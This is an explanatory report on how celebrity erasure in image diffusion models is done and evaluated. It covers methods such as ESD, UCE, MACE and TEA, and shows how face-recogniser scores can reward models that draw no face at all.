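# Removing the face and forgetting the person: how celebrity erasure in image models is tested

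## What does it mean for an image model to forget a named person?

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as an art style, a logo, nudity or a particular person. Researchers also call this unlearning, and say the edited model has "forgotten" the concept. Celebrities are a common test case because a model trained on web photographs can often produce a convincing portrait from a famous name, and software can recognise the celebrity in it. The person to be erased is called the target identity.

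Researchers use "forgetting" as a metaphor for several different outcomes. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how an image model turns a typed name into a face.

### From a name to a face

A user might type "Odile Marchbank in a garden", naming an invented film actress, into a text-to-image diffusion model. Most erasure research uses the openly available Stable Diffusion family. In these models, a text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Each vector also reflects other words in the prompt. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains that in CLIP, the encoder of the older Stable Diffusion models, information flows from each word to the words after it, while in T5, which some newer models add, it flows both ways. The vector for "garden" therefore carries some information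 from "Marchbank".

A second network generates the image and receives the token vectors through cross-attention. It compares the vector for each region of the unfinished image with every token's vector, and the better the match, the more of that token's information it adds to the region. The name's tokens have a strong influence where a head is forming. The newer models Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use joint attention layers, in which text and image positions all exchange information, but the name still enters through the text encoder.

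The picture begins as random noise. At each step, the network estimates which part of the current picture is noise, and the program subtracts some of it. This repeats, often about fifty times, until a clean image remains. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed code of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. The name shifts every estimate slightly towards pictures that resemble Marchbank, and together these shifts produce her face. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so researchers judge a model on many images per prompt.

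The tilt comes from training. Developers collect captioned photographs, add a random amount of noise to each, and adjust the network until it predicts the added noise well. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) gives the quantity that training minimises, slightly simplified here, as the average of ‖ε − ε̂(z, c, t)‖², where ε is the added noise, ε̂ the network's prediction, z the noisy compressed image, c the caption and t the step. Nobody marks which pixels are a face or which words are a name, but if enough photographs with "Odile Marchbank" in the caption show the same woman, training strengthens the link between those words and her features because that link lowers the error.

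In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many photographs of a person an image model needs in its training data to reproduce their face. They studied 400 celebrities, who ranged from hardly appearing in LAION, the web-scraped collection behind Stable Diffusion, to appearing tens of thousands of times. They generated 1,000 images of each and measured how closely the faces matched the real ones. Scores were near zero for rarely photographed people and jumped at about 364 photographs in versions 1.1 and 1.5 of the model, and at 527 in version 2.1. These figures are rough because they come from comparing different people, since retraining the model with more or fewer pictures of one person would have cost too much. Still, when 15 people rated the generated faces, their judgments matched the threshold 82.5% of the time.

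The exceptions matter more for erasure. Only 172 photographs carried the name "Thandiwe Newton", yet the model drew her well. Another 12,177 carried the spelling "Thandie Newton", and the text encoder gives the two names nearly identical vectors. A likeness depends on many inputs with similar vectors, and the official name is only one of them.

### Why people want names erased, and why developers edit

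Sexual deepfakes are the most urgent reason to make image models forget named people. On 14 September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney's Office (2026) announced in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* that it had taken over the domains of sites selling AI-generated sexual imagery of about 1,200 real people. They were overwhelmingly women, and most were public figures such as actors, politicians and athletes. The office called it the largest known seizure of its kind. Lane (2026) reports in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* that the seizures stemmed from one woman's complaint, that prosecutors had charged nobody, and that the District Attorney acknowledged many more such sites were running. But the makers allegedly started from existing photographs and videos of their victims, so a model that no longer responded to typed names would not have stopped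 them.

A less prominent motive for erasing a person is to prevent fake endorsements, since a generated face can make a celebrity appear to promote a product. Another is privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to have companies erase their personal data. Researchers often interpret this right as covering models trained on the data, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that this interpretation is still disputed.

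These motives call for different things. A deepfake victim wants certain pictures not to exist, whatever the model was trained on. Someone exercising a right of erasure may object to any use of her photographs, and Bogen and colleagues stress that her request might have nothing to do with the model's outputs.

Retraining the model from scratch without her photographs seems to satisfy at least the data-protection request, but developers avoid it, mainly because of the cost. Verma and colleagues estimate that finding one person's threshold by experiment would take a series of training runs costing about $10 million. Thousands of people might ask for erasure, and even if a developer handled their requests in batches, it would have to retrain the model repeatedly. Editing the existing model is far cheaper. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) measured between 30 and 3,000 seconds per concept in *EMMA*,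 a benchmark of erasure methods.

### Three standards of forgetting

The most modest goal for such an edit is that the person's name no longer produces their likeness. This report calls that the name standard. Most erasure methods train towards it, and most tests measure it. Pham and colleagues define it as a small probability of drawing the target for every prompt on a fixed list, which guarantees nothing about prompts off the list. *TRACE* (2025) uses a stricter version, in which a model does not know a word if the word changes the output no more than a neutral placeholder would.

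The any-input standard is much harder to meet, because it requires that no input produce the likeness, whether that input is a nickname, a misspelling, a description or a vector fed straight into the network. To show the gap, Pham and colleagues trained a small model to draw handwritten digits from a "prompt" of eight numbers, then retrained it so that the prompt for 0 produced the other nine digits. When they searched a grid of possible prompts, they found others that still produced zeros with high probability. Nobody can search every input to a full-sized model, and Pham and colleagues suspect that for some models a long enough prompt might always recover the target. They therefore propose scoring a model by the simplest input that does so. Reporting two separate figures is more practical. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports how often direct prompts fail to produce the concept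 and how often indirect prompts recover it through associated cues.

The never-trained standard requires the edited model to behave like a model whose training data never included the person. Researchers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues keep the quotation marks, with good reason, because the standard is hard to apply. Somebody has to decide which photographs count, including whether to count family pictures or shots where the person stands in the background. Captions are a poor guide, since Verma and colleagues found that only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a person or art style actually contained it. A model can also generalise from the remaining data to reproduce what its developers left out. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on Creative Commons pictures, which can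 still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because people had shared holiday photographs from Disney World.

A model can meet the name standard and fail the other two. Suppose a developer edits a model and then enters "a portrait of Odile Marchbank" two hundred times. Every picture shows a stranger, so the model meets the name standard. Then a user types "the red-haired detective in *Harbour Nine*", the invented television series that made her famous, and the model draws Marchbank. It had trained on thousands of stills captioned with the title and the role but not her name, and the edit didn't break the link between those words and her face. The model therefore fails the any-input standard. It also fails the never-trained standard, because a model that had never seen those stills would have drawn a different red-haired detective. Suppose the developer later trains the model further on photographs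 of other celebrities, and prompts with Marchbank's name produce her face again. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect with Jennifer Aniston. Pictures of other people could hardly have taught the model Marchbank's face, so the model probably retained it after the edit.

### Removal and concealment

The edit to the Marchbank model was concealment, because it blocked the ordinary route from her name to her likeness but left intact what the model had learned about her. Removal would mean the model could no longer produce her likeness by any route that depends on what it learned about her.

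That last qualification is needed for systems like Arc2Face, the face generator that *PIU* (2026) studies. Arc2Face takes a face embedding, a list of numbers computed from a face, instead of a written prompt. If it is given the embedding of a new photograph of Marchbank, it may well draw her even if its training data contained no picture of her, because the photograph supplies the likeness. Taken literally, the any-input standard would therefore fail a model that had never learned what she looks like.

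In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction based on how the edit works. In what they call guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the prompt's influence on denoising, and the underlying knowledge may survive. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes images of the concept itself unlikely, so the model produces something similar to the target even when the prompt still steers towards it. They also explain that a coherent picture of something else doesn't show whether the model has lost the concept or is avoiding it, because a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even from a string of random letters.

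Removing a concept seems to harm a model's ability to draw other things more than concealing it does, which may be part of why concealment is common. Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on objects and art styles, not people. They searched for inputs that would revive the erased concept. With the three methods that best withstood this search, the model drew unrelated concepts recognisably in only 52 to 60% of images, compared with 70 to 75% for the other four.

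Authors use different terms. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" only for taking examples out of the training data, and "suppression" for making an output less likely. They consider most unlearning in generative AI to be suppression, whatever its inventors call it.

### What the erased model draws instead

Whichever standard one picks, somebody or something has to look at the pictures and decide whether the target is in them. Given "a portrait of Odile Marchbank", an erased model may produce:

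1. no person at all, perhaps an empty garden or a patterned surface;
2. a person whose face is out of sight or ruined, because she has turned away, the frame cuts off her head, or her features have melted into a smear;
3. a person with a stranger's face;
4. Marchbank, still recognisable.

If the model still produces a recognisable Marchbank, the erasure has clearly failed. Developers usually hope to see a stranger's face instead, and the best examples change little else. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) erases Angelina Jolie and Brad Pitt from image generators, and its sample pictures lose the identity but keep the background, lighting and pose.

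The empty garden and the ruined face are harder to classify. The usual test uses a face recogniser, which cannot identify Marchbank in either picture, so both lower the score meant to measure her presence. Farashah and colleagues warn that a method can do well on that score by producing images without a face while the model still retains the identity, and they report separately how often a face appears.

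Such pictures are arguably good enough, because the likeness is gone and nobody can make a convincing deepfake from an empty garden. But *TRACE* compares the name with a neutral placeholder, and the result depends on which placeholder is used. If it is "a person", a model that had forgotten Marchbank would treat hers as a name it had never seen in training, and draw somebody. A model that draws an empty garden only for her name still distinguishes her from everyone else. If the placeholder is "object", which *TRACE* suggests, the empty garden looks like a good result. A person with a smeared face is harder to judge, because the hair, build and clothes may still be Marchbank's.

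Given a person's name, an image model may produce a picture with no person in it, or of a person with no usable face. The question is whether this counts as forgetting her, or whether the model has merely stopped drawing the face that software would use to recognise her.

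## How do erasure methods change what a name produces?

After an edit breaks the link between "Odile Marchbank" and her face, the model still draws something when a user types her name. Some erasure methods specify the replacement by redirecting the name to an anchor, such as "a person", another individual or an empty prompt. Others only push the model away from the picture it used to produce. This difference may explain why some edited models draw a stranger and others draw no person at all.

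### ESD: training the model away from its own prediction

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) presented Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method researchers compare most later methods with. A developer using ESD needs only the target's name, not photographs, because the model's own predictions serve as training material.

ESD reverses classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes pictures follow their prompts more closely. At each denoising step, the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two noise predictions is the prompt's contribution, and the program exaggerates it:

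guided prediction = ε̂(z, ∅) + α[ε̂(z, c) − ε̂(z, ∅)]

Here z is the noisy compressed image, c the prompt, ∅ the empty prompt and α a number greater than 1. The step number is left out for brevity.

ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original network, ε̂₀, and trains another copy so that its prediction for the name moves towards

ε̂₀(z, ∅) − η[ε̂₀(z, c) − ε̂₀(z, ∅)]

The minus sign makes the name's contribution steer the image away from the person, and η sets how strongly. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the full formula for the loss, which is the average squared distance between the trained network's prediction for the name and this target. Gandikota and colleagues derive the target from the rule that the more clearly an image x shows the concept c, the less likely the edited model should be to produce it. In symbols, P(x) ∝ P₀(x) / P₀(c|x)^η, where P₀ is the original model's probability.

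To erase Marchbank, the program starts from noise and has the network under training partly denoise a picture of "Odile Marchbank". The frozen copy then makes two predictions for this half-formed picture, one with an empty prompt and one with her name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the push towards showing any face is 1 with the empty prompt and 4 with her name, while the push towards her particular features is 0 with the empty prompt and 3 with her name. If η is 1, the target for her features is 0 − 3 = −3, which is what the developer wants. But the target for showing any face is 1 − (4 − 1) = −2. The subtraction reverses both pushes because her name makes the frozen copy predict a human face as well as her particular features.

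The program adjusts the weights slightly towards these values and starts again with fresh noise. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times per concept. They offer two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters, so it acts mainly when the prompt contains the name. ESD-u changes the other layers and weakens the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. When they used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed some of his traits from pictures in other artists' styles. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that ESD-u can badly degrade other concepts, and uses ESD-x for that reason.

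*All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to replace erased concepts with completely unrelated ones. This is unsurprising, because ESD's training target specifies what to avoid but not what to generate instead.

### UCE: giving the name another concept's meaning

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does specify a replacement and involves no training. The method, introduced by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edits two matrices in each cross-attention layer. One matrix, W_k, turns a token's vector into a key, which the layer compares with each region of the picture to set how much weight the token has there. The other, W_v, turns the same vector into a value, the information that the region receives.

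Let W₀ be either of these matrices before the edit, c the vector for the name, a the vector for the anchor, and p the vector for a concept the developer wants to preserve. UCE looks for the new matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖Wc − W₀a‖² + Σ ‖Wp − W₀p‖²

The first sum runs over everything to be erased, and asks the new matrix to treat each name as the old one treated its anchor. The second runs over everything to be preserved, and asks for no change. Because this is an ordinary least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to points, a formula gives the answer directly:

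W = (Σ W₀acᵀ + Σ W₀ppᵀ)(Σ ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ)⁻¹

Farashah and colleagues timed UCE at about 2 seconds, against roughly 0.7 hours for ESD.

A toy example shows what the formula can and can't do. Each vector has two numbers: (1, 0) for "a person", (1, 1) for "Odile Marchbank", and (1, ½) for her invented sister Cleo, who looks rather like her. The old matrix produces a single number, the strength of the Marchbank family's features: 0 for "a person", 10 for Odile and 5 for Cleo. The developer erases Odile with the anchor "a person", and lists only "a person" for preservation. The new matrix then produces 0 for all three, which erases Cleo as well as Odile. If the developer adds Cleo to the preservation list, the matrix should produce 0 for "a person", 0 for Odile and 5 for Cleo, but no matrix with two entries can do that. The least-squares compromise produces about 1.7 for all three, so some of Odile's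 features remain, most of Cleo's are lost, and "a person" gains a trace of the family's features.

Real vectors have several hundred numbers, which makes it much easier to separate one name from another, but only up to a limit. Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists' styles and measured how well pictures of unrelated scenes still matched their captions. The score was 31.3 for the original model, 30.1 after 100 erasures and 21.1 after 500, by which point the pictures had deteriorated badly. The limit seems to be lower for celebrities. In experiments published with a later method, MACE, pictures of other celebrities deteriorated rapidly once UCE had erased more than ten.

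In a prompt such as "Odile Marchbank in a garden", UCE replaces the key and value at the last token of the name with those for "a person". The parts of the image where a head is forming then receive the value for "a person" from that token. If the edit works perfectly, the name no longer contributes any information about Marchbank, but the vectors for the later words, "in a garden", still carry some information about her.

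### MACE: cleaning up the other words

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, demonstrated this leak with the word "puppy". They replaced its vector with that of the end-of-prompt marker, and the model still produced a puppy. MACE (for "mass concept erasure") therefore addresses the words around the name first, then the name itself.

The opening step resembles UCE, with a different target. For a word such as "garden", let f be its vector in "Odile Marchbank in a garden" and g its vector in "a person in a garden". MACE finds the new key matrix that minimises

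Σ ‖Wf − W₀g‖² + λ Σ ‖Wp − W₀p‖²

so that "garden" next to her name gets the key it would have had next to "a person". It does the same for the values. The second sum again protects other concepts, using everyday image captions by default, and λ sets how much that protection counts. The objective leaves the name's own keys alone, because other people may share parts of it.

MACE then trains a small adapter for each target, a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to the key and value matrices. The original model draws eight pictures of the target, and a segmentation program outlines the region that shows the person. Training shrinks the attention that this region pays to the name:

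minimise Σ ‖A ⊙ M‖²

A is the map of attention to one of the name's tokens, M is a mask equal to 1 inside the outlined region and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies them point by point. The sum covers all the name's tokens and all the cross-attention layers. After 50 training steps, attention to Marchbank's name is low in the region where she would appear.

The training concentrates on a late part of the denoising process. Lu and colleagues reason that a picture of "Bill Clinton" starts as a vague outline that could become almost anyone and only later acquires a particular identity. Changing the early steps would therefore affect images of everyone else named Bill. Finally, another least-squares fit merges the adapters, so one set of weights reproduces what each adapter does to its own target.

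To see what each part of the method contributes, they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with parts of the method left out. The table gives the recognition and retention rates. The recognition rate is the share of pictures made from erased names in which a face recogniser still identifies the target. The retention rate is the share of pictures of other celebrities that it still identifies correctly.

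| Version of MACE | Recognition rate (lower is better) | Retention rate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Edit to neighbouring words only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| Adapters added, merged by weighted average | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| Adapters added, merged by least squares | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Same, with training focused on late steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Editing the neighbouring words alone cut recognition by nearly 30 points, which suggests that those words carry much of a person's identity. The weighted average nearly eliminated the erased celebrities, but it also made two thirds of the pictures of everyone else unrecognisable, so its near-perfect recognition rate for the erased celebrities partly reflects general damage.

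GLoCE (2025) also uses one small module per target, but adds a gate to each. According to Farashah and colleagues, the developer calibrates the gate to stay closed for similar concepts, and the module changes only the parts of the picture that open it. Pictures of other celebrities therefore barely change. Each picture takes about 20% longer to generate because the model has to run the modules and check the gates.

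### AdvUnlearn and TEA: changing the text encoder

Instead of changing how the image network responds to the name, a developer can change the vectors that reach it. AdvUnlearn builds on ESD's objective and adds two things. It trains against attack prompts, which an optimiser searches for because they bring the concept back, and it penalises changes to a set of retained concepts. In outline, it minimises

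L_ESD(attack prompts) + γ · L_retain

where L_ESD is the ESD loss, L_retain measures how far the edited model's predictions for retained concepts have moved, and γ sets the balance. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, AdvUnlearn's inventors tried editing various layers of the text encoder and the image network, and found that editing the text encoder withstood attacks best. The repeated search for attacks is slow: Farashah and colleagues put the training time at about 15 hours.

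Their own method, Text Encoder Alignment (TEA), takes about 5 seconds and uses a different objective, based on pairs of prompts. For "Odile Marchbank reading in a café", an anchor prompt might be "a woman reading in a café". For each celebrity, a language model wrote 10 prompts with the name and 5 anchor prompts for each of those. TEA then trains two networks with opposing goals. A small discriminator network, D, receives a token's vector and estimates the probability that it came from a prompt with the name. The text encoder, τ, learns to produce vectors that D can't tell apart.

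If p_c is a prompt with the name and p_a an anchor prompt, the discriminator maximises the average of

log D(τ(p_c)) + log(1 − D(τ(p_a)))

which is highest when it gives name prompts a probability near 1 and anchor prompts a probability near 0. The encoder minimises

λ₁ · average of −log(1 − D(τ(p_c))) + λ₂ · average of [1 − cos(τ(p_a), τ₀(p_a))]

where τ₀ is the original encoder. The λ₁ term rewards the encoder when the discriminator mistakes a Marchbank vector for an anchor vector. The λ₂ term keeps the anchor vectors pointing in nearly their original directions, so that "a woman reading in a café" still means what it did. TEA applies this to every word in the prompt, for the same reason that MACE edits neighbouring words.

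Farashah and colleagues also prove a bound on what remains:

R(name prompts) ≤ R(anchor prompts) + ½d

R is the probability that a picture shows the concept, and ½d is the largest gap that any classifier of a suitable kind can find between the two sets of vectors. Suppose the best classifier flags 30% of the vectors from name prompts and 5% of those from anchor prompts. Then name prompts can produce pictures of Marchbank at most 25 percentage points more often than anchor prompts do. The bound covers only the prompts it is measured on, so it gives no guarantee for an odd spelling of her name or a description of one of her roles if the developer didn't include such prompts.

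It also doesn't cover routes that bypass the text encoder. TEA leaves the image network unchanged, so the network still has whatever it learned about Marchbank's face, and anyone who can swap the original encoder back in can recover the old model. In the terms used earlier, TEA conceals by design. That may be adequate for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it offers much less when the company publishes the weights.

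### Why the anchor should matter

When an edited model generates a picture, the program still applies classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates any remaining difference between the responses to the name and the empty prompt. To extend the ESD example and its invented numbers, suppose α is 5, each edit reaches its target exactly, and the response to the empty prompt stays the same. Suppose also that "a person" pushes towards a face with strength 4, as Marchbank's name did, but adds none of her features.

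| What the name now does | Push towards any face | Push towards her features |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 1 + 5 × (4 − 1) = 16 | 0 + 5 × (3 − 0) = 15 |
| ESD | 1 + 5 × (−2 − 1) = −14 | 0 + 5 × (−3 − 0) = −15 |
| Empty anchor | 1 + 5 × (1 − 1) = 1 | 0 + 5 × (0 − 0) = 0 |
| Anchor "a person" | 1 + 5 × (4 − 1) = 16 | 0 + 5 × (0 − 0) = 0 |

All three edits stop the name from producing Marchbank's features, but they have very different effects on whether it produces a face. With "a person" or "celebrity" as the anchor, the name still prompts the model to draw one. With an empty anchor, the name no longer prompts the model to draw a person, so any face must come from the rest of the prompt or from chance. ESD goes further and steers the image away from faces.

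This suggests that faceless outputs, the pictures in which a detector finds no face, should be more common when an edit doesn't steer the model toward drawing a person. The arithmetic only illustrates the idea, because a real prediction contains thousands of numbers that don't divide neatly into "a face" and "her face", and training never reaches its target exactly.

Some evidence is consistent with this. Farashah and colleagues counted faces in pictures made from erased names. ESD and AdvUnlearn, which share the reversed guidance, generally produced the fewest, while UCE and TEA nearly always produced a face. Lu and colleagues had noticed earlier, in their MACE experiments, that ESD's pictures of erased celebrities often strayed from a human likeness.

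But these methods differ in more than their anchors. ESD trains at all stages of denoising, including the early steps when the outline of a head first appears. MACE mostly skips those steps in training, which might preserve faces whatever the anchor. The rest of the prompt matters too, since "a portrait of" implies a person even if the name contributes nothing. A better test would use one method, change only the anchor from "a person" to an empty prompt, and compare how many faces each version produces.

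Some newer methods make the anchor's content harder to predict. Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, compute an anchor automatically by subtracting the concept's direction from the vector for the whole prompt:

anchor = e − (e · s)s

Here e is the vector for the prompt, s is the vector for the concept, and both have length 1. Training then makes the picture match what is left after the subtraction. For "nudity" in a beach scene, the remainder is presumably the beach and the people. The remainder could be less helpful for a celebrity, because the vector for "Odile Marchbank" probably contains "woman" and "actress" as well as whatever is unique to her. Subtracting that vector might remove the person from the prompt along with her identity. If so, this kind of anchor would need "a person" added back for celebrities.

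### What happened when researchers chose better anchors

*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies anchor choice directly. It argues that a good anchor is a sibling of the target, meaning that it belongs to the same category but lacks the target's defining traits. Some of the target survives if the anchor is too close, and the edit damages more of the surrounding concepts if it is too far away.

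SELECT finds such an anchor in three steps. First, a large language model proposes siblings. A smaller language model then estimates how strongly each candidate evokes words associated with the target, and SELECT discards those with strong associations. For Marchbank, that would rule out a co-star from *Harbour Nine*. Finally, SELECT puts each remaining candidate into the target's prompts and picks the one that makes the most natural sentences, measured by how easily a language model predicts them.

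Zhang and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and tried to preserve another 100. They compared the chosen anchors with the fixed anchor "a person" under two erasure methods, MACE and SPEED. Like UCE, SPEED edits weights by formula. The combined score is higher when the recognition rate is low and the retention rate is high.

| Method and anchor | Recognition rate | Retention rate | Combined score |
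|---|---|---|---|
| SPEED, "a person" | 24.2% | 89.3% | 81.99 |
| SPEED, chosen anchors | 12.7% | 88.7% | 87.99 |
| MACE, "a person" | 2.5% | 79.0% | 87.30 |
| MACE, chosen anchors | 1.6% | 76.9% | 86.33 |

Under SPEED, the chosen anchors roughly halved the recognition rate and had almost no adverse effect on other celebrities. Under MACE, they lowered the combined score because retention fell by about two points while recognition, already close to zero, had little room to improve. One likely reason is that MACE uses the anchor only for the words around the name and suppresses the name itself by other means, so a better anchor makes less difference. Another possible reason, suggested by Zhang and colleagues, is that SELECT picks each celebrity's anchor separately, so with 100 targets the edits may disturb the same neighbouring people.

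These results show that the choice of anchor can matter a great deal for one method and hardly at all for another. They don't settle the question of faceless outputs, because "a person" refers to a human being and a sibling of a celebrity presumably does too. The comparison therefore varies only which person the model should draw.

SELECT's experiments on objects did include an empty anchor, and the results complicate the hypothesis. Across nine objects erased with SPEED, an image classifier still recognised the target in 46% of pictures with the empty anchor, 36% with a general anchor such as "sky", and 0.5% with the chosen anchor. For dogs, the figure with the empty anchor was 97.5%. An empty anchor can therefore have the opposite problem and leave the target in the picture. The words around the name may again be responsible, since they can carry the concept even when its own token contributes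 nothing.

Erasing celebrities may also depend less on the choice of anchor than erasing other concepts. Zhang and colleagues took models from which SPEED had erased a concept, copied one cross-attention layer at a time into the original model, and measured how much each layer weakened the concept. A few layers accounted for most of the weakening for celebrities, while the effect was spread across more layers for objects and art styles. They also tried seven kinds of anchor per concept, and the fewest failed for celebrities. This test measured only whether the target faded, so an anchor could succeed whether the celebrity was replaced by a stranger or by an empty garden.

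Farashah and colleagues tested how much the choice of anchor affects TEA when it erases nudity. Their usual anchor prompts described the subject as clothed, for example replacing a topless woman in a garden with a woman in a summer dress. In a second set, they only deleted the words for nudity. Attack prompts succeeded 2.5% of the time with the second set, compared with 1.1% with the usual one, so TEA seems fairly robust to the anchor's wording. But both sets describe people, so the experiment doesn't show how an anchor without a person would affect the results.

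### Old models and new ones

Nearly all of this evidence about celebrities comes from Stable Diffusion v1.4, released in 2022. The main experiments in MACE and SELECT used it, as did the celebrity part of TEA's. The original ESD experiments also used it, but for art styles, nudity and objects. The original UCE paper also concentrated on concepts other than named people. Lu and colleagues give one example of MACE erasing Donald Trump from a faster model that needs only four denoising steps.

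Erasure methods are harder to apply to newer models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which work differently. These models predict a velocity, the direction in which the noisy picture should move, instead of the noise. Their joint attention layers also change the text vectors as they pass through the network, but UCE's formula needs a fixed vector for each name. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD "fundamentally incompatible" with Stable Diffusion 3 because of how that model takes its denoising steps.

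The underlying idea seems to carry over to the newer models, which predict a velocity instead of noise. In *GEM*, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) adapt ESD's objective to these models by replacing each noise prediction with a velocity. An anchor-based objective carries over just as easily, by minimising ‖v(x, c) − v₀(x, a)‖², where v is the edited model's velocity, v₀ the original's, x the noisy picture, c the name and a the anchor. Their method, GEM, combines attraction towards an anchor with repulsion from the target.

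GEM is also one of the few methods with celebrity results on newer architectures. Grebe and colleagues tested it on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 against EraseFlow, an earlier method that trains the model to follow the anchor's whole denoising path when given the target's name. In the comparison with the largest gain, average retention of the celebrities who were meant to be left alone was 16.7% with EraseFlow and 74.7% with GEM. *EraseAnything++* (2026) also includes celebrities among the concepts it erases from FLUX.

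Text-encoder methods are easier to transfer to new models because they don't change the image network. Farashah and colleagues trained TEA's encoders for Stable Diffusion 3.5, then loaded two of them without further training into FLUX, which uses encoders of the same design. This reduced nudity on FLUX, though less than on the models they had trained TEA for directly. They tested celebrities only on Stable Diffusion v1.4, so it is still unknown whether a name erased this way would produce a stranger's face on FLUX or no face at all.

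## How do face-based tests score forgetting, and how can missing faces inflate the score?

A single erasure experiment can produce thousands of pictures, too many to judge by eye, so researchers use software to check whether the erased person appears in each one. Most papers on celebrity erasure use the open-source GIPHY Celebrity Detector (GCD). GCD has to find a face before it can name anyone, and researchers differ in how they treat pictures without a face.

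### From a picture to a name

GIPHY originally built GCD to label GIFs (GIPHY, 2019). The company took every celebrity name from its 50,000 most common searches, more than 2,300 people in all, and trained a recogniser on pictures from its own library and the web. The sets for less famous people contained many pictures of somebody else, so the team grouped the pictures in each set by facial similarity and kept the consistent groups.

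Suppose Odile Marchbank is on the list, and an edited model has drawn "a portrait of Odile Marchbank". GCD passes the picture to MTCNN, a ready-made face detector, which returns a box around each face it finds. If MTCNN returns no box, GCD gives no name. Otherwise the face goes to a recogniser built on ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. The recogniser computes a face embedding, which places photographs of the same person close together, and then predicts a name from the list. The picture counts as recognised if the highest-scoring name, called the top-1 prediction, is Marchbank's.

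The recogniser has no label for strangers. It gives every face it receives one of the 2,300 names, so it labels an unknown woman as the celebrity she most resembles. This does little harm to the test. If the names were spread evenly, it would label a stranger as Marchbank about once in 2,300 pictures, and even a fairly strong resemblance would leave the rate low.

GIPHY tested GCD on pictures of almost 1,000 popular celebrities and reports that 98% of its answers are right when it answers only the 75% of cases where it is most confident. This figure doesn't cover the remaining quarter, where mistakes are presumably more common. GCD also scored 96.8% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test collection of photographs.

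Neither figure applies directly to erasure tests, which use the recogniser's top name even when its confidence is low, and which use generated pictures, including sketches and oil paintings. Results on unedited models are better evidence. When Lu and colleagues tested MACE, GCD correctly identified 96.5% of the unedited model's pictures of the celebrities they planned to erase. This shows that GCD can recognise a good generated likeness, but not whether it can recognise a damaged one.

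### Measuring similarity instead

The other common measure skips the list of names and compares the generated face directly with real photographs. If f(x) is the embedding of the generated face and f(r) that of a reference photograph, their similarity is

cos(f(x), f(r)) = f(x) · f(r) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(r)‖)

The cosine similarity between two face embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and usually near 0 for unrelated people. A researcher can report the average over many pictures, or choose a cut-off and count the pictures that score above it.

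Similarity scoring works for anyone who appears in a few photographs, so it can cover private individuals and people who became famous after GIPHY drew up its list. It also detects partial erasure, such as a face that has drifted halfway from Marchbank's to a stranger's. But someone has to choose the cut-off for a match, and a stricter one makes the same model look more thoroughly erased.

Face similarity scores are also affected by missing faces, because a picture of an empty garden has no face embedding to compare. Suppose 40 of 100 pictures contain a face, with an average similarity of 0.6 to Marchbank. The model scores 0.6 and appears to still draw her if the researcher leaves out the other 60 pictures, but counting each of those as 0 lowers the score to 0.24, which suggests that the model no longer draws her.

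### The standard celebrity test

Much of the field has adopted the test that Lu and colleagues designed for MACE. They chose 200 celebrities whom GCD recognised more than 99% of the time in portraits generated by Stable Diffusion v1.4. They split these into 100 people to erase and 100 to keep, then edited separate copies of the model to erase 1, 5, 10 or all 100 people in the first group.

Each edited model generates pictures of people from five prompts: a portrait, a sketch, an oil painting, an official photo and an image of the person at a public event. It makes 250 pictures of the erased people in the smaller experiments and 2,500 in the largest. In every experiment, it also makes 2,500 pictures of the people it was supposed to keep, 25 of each person.

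GCD's answers give the recognition rate for the erased celebrities, which papers write as Acc_e, and the retention rate for the others, Acc_s. Lu and colleagues combine them in a harmonic mean:

H_c = 2 / [1/(1 − Acc_e) + 1/Acc_s]

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a model can't offset a very poor result on one with a good result on the other. The unedited model keeps everybody recognisable, so it scores 6.8 out of 100. After erasing 100 people, MACE has a recognition rate of 4.3% for them and a retention rate of 84.6%, which gives it a score of 89.8.

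A model that never drew a face for anyone would score 0, because its retention rate would be 0. But a model could draw an empty garden for each erased name and treat everyone else exactly as the unedited model does. Its recognition rate would be 0% and its retention rate would be the original 93.9%, so its H_c would be 96.8, seven points higher than MACE's.

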